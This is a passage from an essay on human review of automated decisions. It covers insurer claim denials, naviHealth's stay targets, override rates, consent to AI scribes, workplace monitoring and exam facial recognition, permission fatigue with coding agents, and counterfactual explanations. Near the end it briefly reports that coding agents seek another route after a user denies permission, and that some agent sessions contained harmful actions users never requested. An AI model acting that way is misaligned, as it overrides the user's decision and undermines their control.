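Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments* (Cigna, 2023) describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. Elsewhere Cigna has said that the system automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, that its denials are less than 1 per cent of all claims, and that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. It also says that PxDx only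 matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. Cigna maintains that a physician individually reviews each claim that fails the match and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

Most of this is compatible with the leaked records. If PxDx denies at most 6 per cent of the claims it checks, then 300,000 denials in two months imply at least 5 million claims, most of which Cigna paid promptly. But no doctor had to review the claims Cigna paid automatically, and the dispute is about the rest. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers, and it is hard to see how a doctor could review a claim individually in 1.2 seconds. It doesn't matter here whether matching codes counts as AI, because the software picked out the claims for denial.

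Members of Cigna's plans who are suing the company asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them proceed as a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. A *Minute Order* (2026) from April gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request. That date may have moved, since the plaintiffs filed two weeks after their own deadline under the order.

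### What an objection costs the reviewer

Even a clerk with plenty of time may have reasons not to object. Suppose the clerk can approve the software's decision with one click but must write a justification to refuse it. The justification may be useful, since it lets a colleague check the override, but it makes refusing more work than approving. The clerk may also risk more blame for overriding the software than for following it. A wrong denial that the clerk approved can be put down to the software, but if the clerk pays a bill that was correctly flagged as a duplicate, the clerk's name is on the payment.

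A simple model shows how these costs combine. Let *p* be the probability, in the clerk's view, that a denial is wrong. Objecting costs the clerk an effort *c*, plus blame *b* if the denial turns out to have been right. Approving a wrong denial also brings blame *b*, but only if somebody traces the mistake to the clerk, which happens with probability *q*. A clerk who cared about nothing else would object when

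p × q × b > c + (1 − p) × b

which means when *p* is greater than (c + b) / (qb + b).

If the insurer traces every mistake and objecting takes no effort, the clerk objects whenever the denial is more likely to be wrong than right. If the insurer traces only one in ten of the mistakes that clerks approve, the clerk must be 91 per cent sure that the denial is wrong before objecting. If objecting also requires filling in a form, which the clerk dislikes a tenth as much as being blamed, even a clerk who is certain that the denial is wrong gains nothing by objecting.

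Real clerks may also care about the patient and so object more often than this. On these numbers, though, the form deters objections much less than the uneven blame does. If the insurer traced every mistake, the same form would raise the clerk's threshold only from 50 to 55 per cent. An insurer that wants honest objections could therefore keep the form, provided it audits approvals as carefully as overrides.

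### nH Predict

Managers can also measure reviewers by how closely their results match the software's. The best-documented example is naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its clients are Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in a 2023 series for the health news site STAT.

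NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home and sets a target discharge date. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, runs the tool, gathers the medical records and either asks for more days or recommends a denial. A naviHealth physician then makes the final decision on whether to stop paying.

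Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The tool predicted that she could leave after 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that she no longer qualified for care, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes recorded extreme pain, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. In the meantime Walter, who died in late 2022, had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

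Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, although posts about nH Predict usually blame UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, the year after her denial. In her case, a physician relied on the prediction when the notes suggested otherwise. The performance targets came later, so her case can't show their effect.

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and in 2023 narrowed this to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to the combined stays of a case manager's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

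This leaves little room for an unusual patient. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay was 13.2 days by the tool's prediction, although a doctor had prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. For a case manager with 27 patients predicted to stay 17 days each, the 1 per cent allowance is about four and a half days in total, and one patient like that would need more than three times as much.

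The target would be hard to meet even if the tool were right on average. Suppose predicted stays average 17 days and patients' real needs vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who gave 100 patients exactly the care they needed would, by chance alone, miss the 1 per cent target about 42 per cent of the time and the 3 per cent target about 26 per cent of the time. Case managers could meet the target reliably only by making stays fit the predictions.

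Former case managers told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, which included paperwork deadlines as well as the length of stays. Another case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything properly. Employees who repeatedly tried to extend stays said managers asked them whether they needed retraining. Lynch also said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing, so a patient's disagreement could also count against the case manager.

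The target applied to the case managers, so the physician might have corrected for its effect on their recommendations. But when staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations to extend care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document. Even a conscientious physician would have depended on records gathered by a case manager with a target to meet, and would have had less reason to review a case closely if the case manager had not asked for more days.

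UnitedHealth rejects this account. It says medical directors make all adverse coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict is a guide for planning a patient's care. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 per cent target drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that the company did not apply it to individual patients. The spokesperson also said that if case managers missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons.

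A physician could make every final decision and the target could still largely settle the answer beforehand. STAT has strong evidence that the targets existed, because the documents record them, but weaker evidence of how rigidly managers enforced them, which comes from a handful of current and former employees. Its evidence doesn't establish how often the predictions were wrong, and naviHealth has published no study of the tool's accuracy. The "90 per cent error rate" that circulates online comes from a lawsuit. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, it is the share of *challenged* denials that patients got reversed, and the patients who challenge a denial may well have stronger cases.

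The lawsuit began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving two about breach of contract. According to the parties' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The plaintiffs say the company forced those employees to follow the tool. UnitedHealth says physicians, not AI, made the decisions.

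In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool, including the performance reviews and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These records could show whether anyone lost a bonus or a job for disagreeing with the tool, which is uncertain from the public evidence.

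No court has decided whether the physicians' review was real. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies liability and notes that the court has not certified a class. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The court may postpone both dates, because a *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September told the two sides to propose extensions.

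### What a low override rate can prove

Outsiders seldom see internal targets or screen timings, so they often judge a review by how often reviewers change the outputs. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could move a person to another group but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. That is lower than the 3.2 per cent rate among Catalan prison officials.

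The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether counsellors are exercising judgment, as it was for the claims clerks. If the software put one person in 200 in the wrong group, counsellors who caught 90 per cent of these mistakes and wrongly changed one correct result in 1,000 would override only about 0.55 per cent of all results.

Someone who knows how often the software errs can learn more. Reviewers cannot correct more mistakes than the total number of outputs they change, so

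hit rate ≤ override rate / error rate

If the Polish software put one person in ten in the wrong group, counsellors who changed fewer than one result in 100 corrected fewer than a tenth of its mistakes. A questionnaire that sorts people into three groups plausibly errs at least that often, but the override rate does not reveal the error rate. To measure it, an investigator would have to independently reassess a random sample of cases.

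A low override rate can also hide influence that reviewers exert before the system makes a recommendation. Züger and colleagues interviewed bank employees in Germany, who said they sometimes processed an application by hand when the software's form could not properly record the applicant's situation. A count of overrides would miss these cases because there was no automated recommendation to override.

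### Working conditions in German banks

That study, *Crediting Humans* by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), is one of the few to examine which working conditions affect reviewers in practice. The researchers, most of them at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people about consumer loans of up to about a million euros. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, financial regulators and staff of Schufa, the credit agency whose scores German banks use.

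The banks' software gives each application a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the application should fail. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, and the adviser must pass the case to a risk analyst, who considers further evidence and can decide largely independently of the software. The banks thus reserve their most expensive scrutiny for yellow cases. The weakness is that an application wrongly marked green or red may never reach an analyst.

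Employees can also depart from a clear recommendation, and some described cases where this mattered. One applicant had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. In another case, an employee persuaded a manager to process a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

Züger and colleagues identify several conditions that make bank employees more or less likely to contradict the software. A bonus for accurate forecasts may make an employee cautious, while a bonus for the volume of lending may encourage risk. Employees who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may study a case for longer but be less willing to contradict the software. It also matters whether the bank lets staff criticise the system openly and corrects the faults they report. Reviewers also need to know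 what kind of software they are using. The banks used fairly simple rules written on management's instructions, but some employees called the system AI and overestimated what it could do.

The interviews record what people in the industry believe affects their decisions. The researchers did not measure override rates or check whether the employees' exceptions turned out well, and staff may more readily remember the cases in which they rescued a deserving applicant. The study does not list time pressure as a factor, perhaps because analysts see only some of the applications, but the researchers did not measure workloads. The findings about incentives and blame fit what former naviHealth employees described in a different country and industry.

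### When discretion makes decisions worse

Some of the German interviewees described overrides that hurt customers. An adviser recalled colleagues in the credit department refusing a sound business because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher reported that one lender would turn down a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. A gut feeling can reflect long experience or prejudice, and the applicant has no way to answer it. Fixed rules at least treat two applicants with the same finances alike. Freedom to adjust an output does not guarantee better results either. The Zurich participants who could change the model's estimates made them slightly worse.

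Restraining discretion in nursing care also had some justification. STAT reports that some nursing homes had kept patients as long as possible to raise their profits, and had sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. One former care coordinator supported nH Predict for this reason. Several employees found it useful for understanding a patient's needs, but complained that managers treated its estimates as deadlines.

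A bank or insurer can limit arbitrary overrides without rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the system. It can require written reasons for both approvals and refusals, ask a second person to check decisions that depart from the recommendation, and judge reviewers by whether their decisions later prove sound. It can also ask for stronger reasons for overrides that would leave the affected person worse off, although this is not always simple in lending, since a loan that borrowers can't repay harms them too.

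By STAT's account, NaviHealth's target set only a maximum length of stay, whereas a target meant to make case managers consistent would also have counted stays that were too short. The 2023 version also included "short stays", among them those of patients who soon had to go back to hospital, so a patient who deteriorated and was readmitted after three days would have improved the case manager's figures.

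## Notice and consent when refusing is not a real option

The patient may have agreed to the software that flagged the knee claim before the clerk saw it. Suppose the plan's enrollment form included a sentence allowing the insurer to "use automated tools to process claims", and the patient signed because the alternative was no insurance. The insurer can then present that signature, along with the clerk's approval, as evidence that it consulted people.

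### What valid consent requires

Medicine has the fullest account of valid consent. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) lists its core elements as disclosure of the relevant facts, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorisation (the patient giving permission). The insurer's form secures only authorisation. It doesn't disclose that the software recommends denials, so even a careful reader could not understand what they were agreeing to.

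In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits a proposal that they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the approved form, so an organisation can collect signatures from people who have not autonomously authorised anything.

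Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. According to the preamble, consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice or can't refuse without detriment. Consent to the use of sensitive data, such as facial measurements that identify a person, must also be explicit.

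Consent can be valid even when refusing would be harmful. A patient with appendicitis may die without surgery, but can still validly consent to it, because the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis and isn't using it to get the patient to agree to something else. It would be different if the surgeon operated only on patients who let the hospital sell their records. The patient would need the operation just as badly, but the hospital would have attached an unrelated condition to it. So one has to ask who made refusing harmful, and whether they could have provided the service without the condition.

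### Employers and other unequal parties

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It concluded that employers should not rely on consent for most of the data they process about employees. The board allows exceptions, such as when a film crew is working in part of an office. Employees there can freely agree to be filmed if those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty.

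Some organisations respond by not asking for consent. In a case before APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, the online university UOC said it had not relied on students' consent to check their identity in exams, because regulators might not regard that consent as free. It relied instead on its contract with the students and its interest in preventing fraud.

Giving notice without claiming consent can be more honest than using a consent form. Claiming consent makes the affected person partly responsible for the process, so an organisation that gives up the claim has to justify the process itself. At least nobody can later tell the student that they agreed, although the student still cannot refuse.

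### Notices that few people read

Consent often fails before the question of refusing arises, because people don't read what they accept. In an experiment first circulated in 2016, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this with 543 students who believed they were joining a new social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up option. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken about a quarter of an hour to read. The terms included a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child, and 98 per cent of participants raised no concern about it.

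The students had little at stake in a social network, and patients may read more carefully. But the sentence about automated tools given to the knee patient would be harder to notice than a clause about a first-born child.

A regulator can require better notices, but people may still not read them. According to Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti 1.1M for biometric data handling violations*, the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) objected that users of the identity app Yoti could accept its privacy policy without opening it. Yoti could make people open the policy, but many would presumably scroll to the end without reading it. The agency also objected that the app processed some data unless users changed a setting. As datenschutz notizen's *Biometric data key GDPR lessons from an AEPD decision* explains, consent under the GDPR requires a clear action, so leaving a default setting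 unchanged does not count as consent.

### AI note-taking in the consulting room

Patients now face this choice during ordinary appointments when a doctor uses an AI scribe, which records their conversation and drafts the medical note. Lawrence and colleagues studied scribes at NYU Langone, a New York health system where doctors ask for spoken consent at the start of each visit. The researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who had already encountered such a tool.

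Of the 103 patients surveyed, 84 (82 per cent) consented when given a brief description of the technology. Only 57 (55 per cent) consented when the description also covered the AI features, the storage of data and the companies involved, about a third fewer. This suggests that doctors could get more patients to agree by telling them less, although this was a survey, not a randomised experiment, and more than 80 per cent of the patients had a college education.

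Other answers suggest that many patients misunderstood the tool. Seventy-seven were comfortable with their doctor using it, but 61 did not want the vendor to have their data. At least 35 must have held both views, even though these tools generally work by sending the recording to the vendor's systems. Many doctors could not have corrected the misunderstanding, because they didn't know how the vendor stored the data either.

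Patients seldom refuse in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California, of a refusal rate below 0.5 per cent over more than 2.5 million uses. In a small palliative-care pilot described in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all 21 patients the doctors asked agreed. But 18 per cent of the New York patients turned down even the brief request in the survey, more than 30 times Kaiser's rate.

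Part of the gap may exist because the patients were different and because refusing in a survey has no consequences. Kaiser's notification also included wall signs in some cases, and a patient who never noticed a sign would count as not having refused. But pressure probably matters too. One New York doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some patients suggested that the front desk ask instead.

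Patients who feel unable to refuse may withhold information instead. In the survey, 35 per cent of patients expected to censor what they said about mental health if the tool was recording, and 51 per cent what they said about illegal activity. The clinic would record their consent, but the doctor would get a less complete history, and a count of refusals would not show this.

Patients may be asked for consent too late or not at all. A patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego sued over a July 2025 appointment, saying he discovered from his visit notes that an AI scribe had recorded it (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Patients filed a similar suit against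 Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, TechTarget reported. If these allegations are true, the patients learned of the recordings too late to refuse them.

Kaiser, which uses the same scribe, Abridge, told reporters that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). But individual doctors may not always follow such a rule. The interview study *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* found that some physicians chose not to introduce the scribe at all in certain encounters. It also describes patients asking partway through a visit for the scribe to be turned off, which suggests that a visible pause button may matter as much as asking for consent at the start.

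### Monitoring at Meta

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees, without asking whether they agreed, that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to use computers as people do, and said it would not use the data in performance reviews. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no opt-out on a work laptop (Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*).

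An employee who objected could therefore only avoid the laptop or leave the job. Meta confirmed that same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which probably discouraged complaints. Platformer noted that the company could not run the programme in Europe because of privacy and labour law.

In June, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes. According to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*, it also let a few groups request exemptions, such as people handling sensitive material and remote workers with slow connections. These exemptions mostly addressed practical problems. Employees who did not want to help train a possible replacement had no grounds to request an exemption.

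Employees could not refuse to take part in Meta's programme, so it has no refusal rate. The nearest figure is the more than 1,800 employees who signed a petition against it, which Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. That is about 2 per cent of the roughly 80,000 people implied by Meta's layoff figures, but signing a petition against one's employer during layoffs takes some courage, so the number who objected was probably much larger. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that data it had collected, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Employees thus got the prospect of a choice after a protest and a security failure, neither of which the original notice had provided for.

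### Exams under facial recognition

The University of Erfurt gave its students five options for exams during the pandemic, and the Thüringer Oberlandesgericht (2025), the higher regional court of Thuringia, had to decide what their choice meant. Students with a computer, webcam and internet connection could take exams off campus. Three other options let students who lacked some of this equipment take the exam on university premises. The fifth was to withdraw and take the exam in its usual form once the infection rules allowed it.

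The only honest way for a student who had the equipment to avoid the monitoring was to withdraw, without knowing how long the wait would be. The student who later sued chose to take her exams off campus, and sat 12, including some trial runs, between June 2020 and February 2021. Software called WISEflow photographed her face at irregular intervals and compared the pictures with a reference image. If the match fell below 99 per cent, the system would alert an examiner, who could start an inquiry into cheating. That never happened to her, but she said she had not dared to look away from the screen.

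The number of students who withdrew would be a poor measure of how many objected. Suppose 40 students in a class of 100 dislike the face recognition enough to travel an hour to avoid it, but not enough to delay their degrees. If the only alternative is to wait, the university will record 100 per cent acceptance. If it offers a supervised exam on campus the same day, acceptance may fall to 60 per cent, although nobody's opinion has changed. An acceptance rate depends on how hard it is to refuse as well as on how people feel about the system, so an organisation can raise it just by making the alternative worse.

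In Baden-Württemberg, another German state, the rules suggest making certain online exams voluntary by offering an on-site exam on the same date, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Überwachung von Online-Klausuren an Hochschulen* (2021). A student who chooses the on-site exam doesn't have to wait for a later date, but one who lives far away still has to pay for the journey.

The Erfurt student won 200 euros, a fifth of the minimum she had asked for, and had to pay 80 per cent of the costs of the case. Press coverage focused on freedom of choice, and heise online's *OLG Ruling* reported that students generally had no real option but to take part. According to Köcher (2026), in *Proctoring illegal?*, the court's reasoning on consent was narrower and rested on the fact that the student had never explicitly agreed to the processing of her biometric data. Choosing an exam format, letting the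 software take a reference image and being able to look up how the system worked did not count as explicit agreement. The university might have avoided that fault by adding a consent tick-box, but this would not have given the student a better alternative.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the Valencian International University 650,000 euros over facial recognition in online exams (MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025)). The agency held that students' consent was invalid because they had no "real and effective alternative", according to ANECA's *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026). ANECA's headline gives a total of 750,000 euros, but the two fines it lists, of 300,000 and 350,000 euros, add up to MLex's figure. The agency had already published a report during the pandemic stating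 that consent required alternatives such as identification in person, according to Identity Week's *Spanish Data Protection Authority publishes paper on face recognition*.

In November 2023 the AEPD adopted a stricter position, under which consent can never justify biometric processing (Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025)). The argument is roughly that consent is free only if there is an alternative, and that a working alternative makes the biometric system unnecessary. This protects people from sham choices, but it seems to go too far, because a slower check may be good enough for those who object to a face scan while the faster scan is still useful to everyone else.

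### Customers at the gym and the airport

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the gym chain Supera more than 90,000 euros for making facial recognition the only way to enter, according to El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios*. The consumer group Facua argued that members could not have consented freely because they had no other way in. Anyone who refused the scan would have had to stop using the gym, so all the remaining customers would have appeared to accept the system.

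The airport operator Aena let passengers at eight Spanish airports board by face scan but kept manual identity checks for everyone else (PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures*). A passenger who declined the scan could still catch the flight, perhaps after a longer queue. The number of people who used the manual checks would therefore be much better evidence of their preferences than any count from the gym, especially if the two queues moved at similar speeds.

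The AEPD also fined Aena, though reports of the amount differ. The dispute was over whether the company had properly assessed its system's risks beforehand. Aena (2025) maintains that it had, and that passengers gave voluntary, informed consent. Even if they did, their consent shows only that they wanted to use the system. A passenger deciding whether to skip a queue cannot audit the security of a biometric database, so someone else still has to check that the system is safe to offer.

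### When people are asked too often

A person who is free to refuse can still approve almost everything if the requests come often enough. AI coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, commonly ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The user is in effect both the reviewer and the person affected, since a bad command may destroy their work.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can disagree with the agent when they consider a whole plan rather than another command.

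Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that they should have refused. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. These are hit rates in signal-detection terms. Without the false-alarm rates, which measure how often testers refused safe requests, one can't tell whether testers had stopped noticing dangerous commands or had become less willing to refuse anything.

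The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with years of files to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to support replacing the requests with an automated check. But independent research has found similar patterns. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) shows that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among people who repeatedly reviewed code written by the agent Copilot. The code may have improved over that time, but reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of most of them, which is consistent with the reviewers themselves having changed.

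In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests because of fatigue and time pressure, so a history of approvals is poor evidence of trust. A vendor that treated this history as a preference and asked for approval less often would be mistaking fatigue for consent.

The requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A typical request shows a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files. Refusing a request may also be ineffective. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a user denies permission, so a user who refuses one command may soon face another with much the same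 effect.

### When a default works better than a question

These results support the strongest defence of defaults, that asking people can protect them less than not asking. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it let through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users can switch the default off, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.

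This default replaces a question that people answered badly with a check on the same danger, and it serves the interest that the question was meant to protect. A sign about an AI scribe spares doctors and patients a conversation, but it adds no such check and protects nobody's privacy. The scribe does let doctors spend less time typing and look at the patient, and three quarters of the New York patients were comfortable with it. Presuming agreement is plausible when nearly everyone would agree if they knew the facts, but 45 per cent of those patients would not. Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking patients to opt in, with information before the visit and a confirmation in the room. They also suggest letting patients accept the scribe for a routine check-up but not for a mental health assessment.

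Erfurt's online exams had a similar defence. The lower court, which had dismissed the student's claim, acknowledged that the power gap made it hard for her to avoid the exams, but said that they let students continue their degrees during the pandemic. This is a good reason to hold exams online but a weaker one to use face recognition, since the appeal court found that the university had less intrusive ways to supervise the exams.

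The insurer's form likewise has one sentence about automated tools that covers both software that pays claims and software that recommends denials. Few patients would mind if software paid their claims within a day, and an insurer could reasonably make that the default. The same patients might well refuse to let software recommend denials if they could do so without losing their insurance.

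## Explanations that let a person contest or change a decision

The denial letter is the first chance for the patient with the knee claim to find out what went wrong, whatever the patient agreed to when enrolling. A letter that gives only the code for "duplicate" and an address for appeals is little help. The patient needs to know that software recommended the denial, which two bills it compared, why it treated them as one operation, and what would have led the insurer to pay.

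How the patient can use this information depends on where the fault lies. If the clinic wrote down the wrong knee, the patient can ask it to correct the record. If the record is right but the software ignores which knee a bill is for, the patient has to dispute the rule. In other cases the facts and the rule are both sound, and a person can get a different answer only by changing their circumstances, such as by paying off a debt before applying for another loan. An explanation that helps with one of these may be useless for the others.

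### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The lender can give this *counterfactual explanation* without describing its model, which may contain millions of numbers that no applicant could follow. Wachter and colleagues hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

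To find one, they hold the model fixed and search for an altered version x' of the person's data x that gets the desired score y' while changing as little as possible:

minimise λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the model's score for the altered data, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the researchers raise λ until the search finds data that score close enough to it. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two factors.

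Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, objected that this method could tell people to change something fixed, such as their age. They were interested in *recourse*, which they define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things that are in their power to alter. Their search considers only A(x), the set of changes open to that person:

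minimise c(x, x') subject to x' being in A(x) and f(x') being favourable

The function c measures how much effort the change would take the person. A(x) can include rules, for example that people can gain a degree but not lose one. If nothing in A(x) produces a favourable result, the person has no recourse under the model. The researchers' software can prove this for models that add up weighted factors, usually in under a tenth of a second.

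### A loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows and approves those who reach 100:

score = 2 × income in thousands − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years at address

An applicant with an income of 40,000, one missed payment and two years at the same address scores 80 − 30 + 10 = 60. The table lists four ways to reach 100.

| Change | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Years at address | Score |
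| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earn 20,000 more | 60 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Stay eight more years | 40 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Earn 10,000 more and stay four more years | 50 | 1 | 6 | 100 |
| Delete a wrongly recorded missed payment and stay two more years | 40 | 0 | 4 | 100 |

The best of the first three depends on the cost function c. A year at the same address adds as many points as 2,500 in extra income, so an applicant who would find it easier to earn that much more than to stay another year should try to earn more. The lender doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant unless it asks.

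The last row is only partly a change in circumstances. If the applicant never missed a payment, the correct score is 90, and the search should have started from there. The applicant would then need only 5,000 more in income, or two more years at the address. But a lender looking for changes applicants can make would probably leave missed payments out of A(x), since nobody can undo them. It would then advise the applicant to earn 20,000 more, and the applicant might spend years trying without learning that a mistake in the record accounted for three quarters of the shortfall.

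Wachter and colleagues let their search vary any factor, partly so that people could use the results to check their data for mistakes. Ustun and colleagues restrict their search, which makes sense when the purpose is to give advice rather than find errors. Even an unrestricted search exposes a mistake only if it happens to return the factor that is wrong, so it is safer to send the applicant the recorded data as well.

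### Factors nobody can change

An explanation can be good evidence against a decision rule even when it offers no useful advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They then calculated what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. One black student would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. The student can't change their race, but the explanation shows that the prediction depends on it. Wachter and colleagues note that this would not by itself prove illegal discrimination, but it would give the student something to contest. A search limited to feasible changes would have left out race and produced advice only about grades and exam scores.

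Sometimes a model leaves people unable to change a decision because of a choice its designers could easily have made differently. Ustun and colleagues trained several models to predict credit card default from data on 30,000 people, varying a setting that controls how many factors each model uses. The setting had little effect on accuracy, but models with fewer factors left some people with no way to gain approval and made it harder for the others. Under these models, the typical person who could still gain approval had to move at least one factor by 39 percentile places, compared with 20 under the models that used more factors. The researchers found that some people had no way to gain approval because of a factor that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. A lender could instead use a factor that records only recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting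 against a person.

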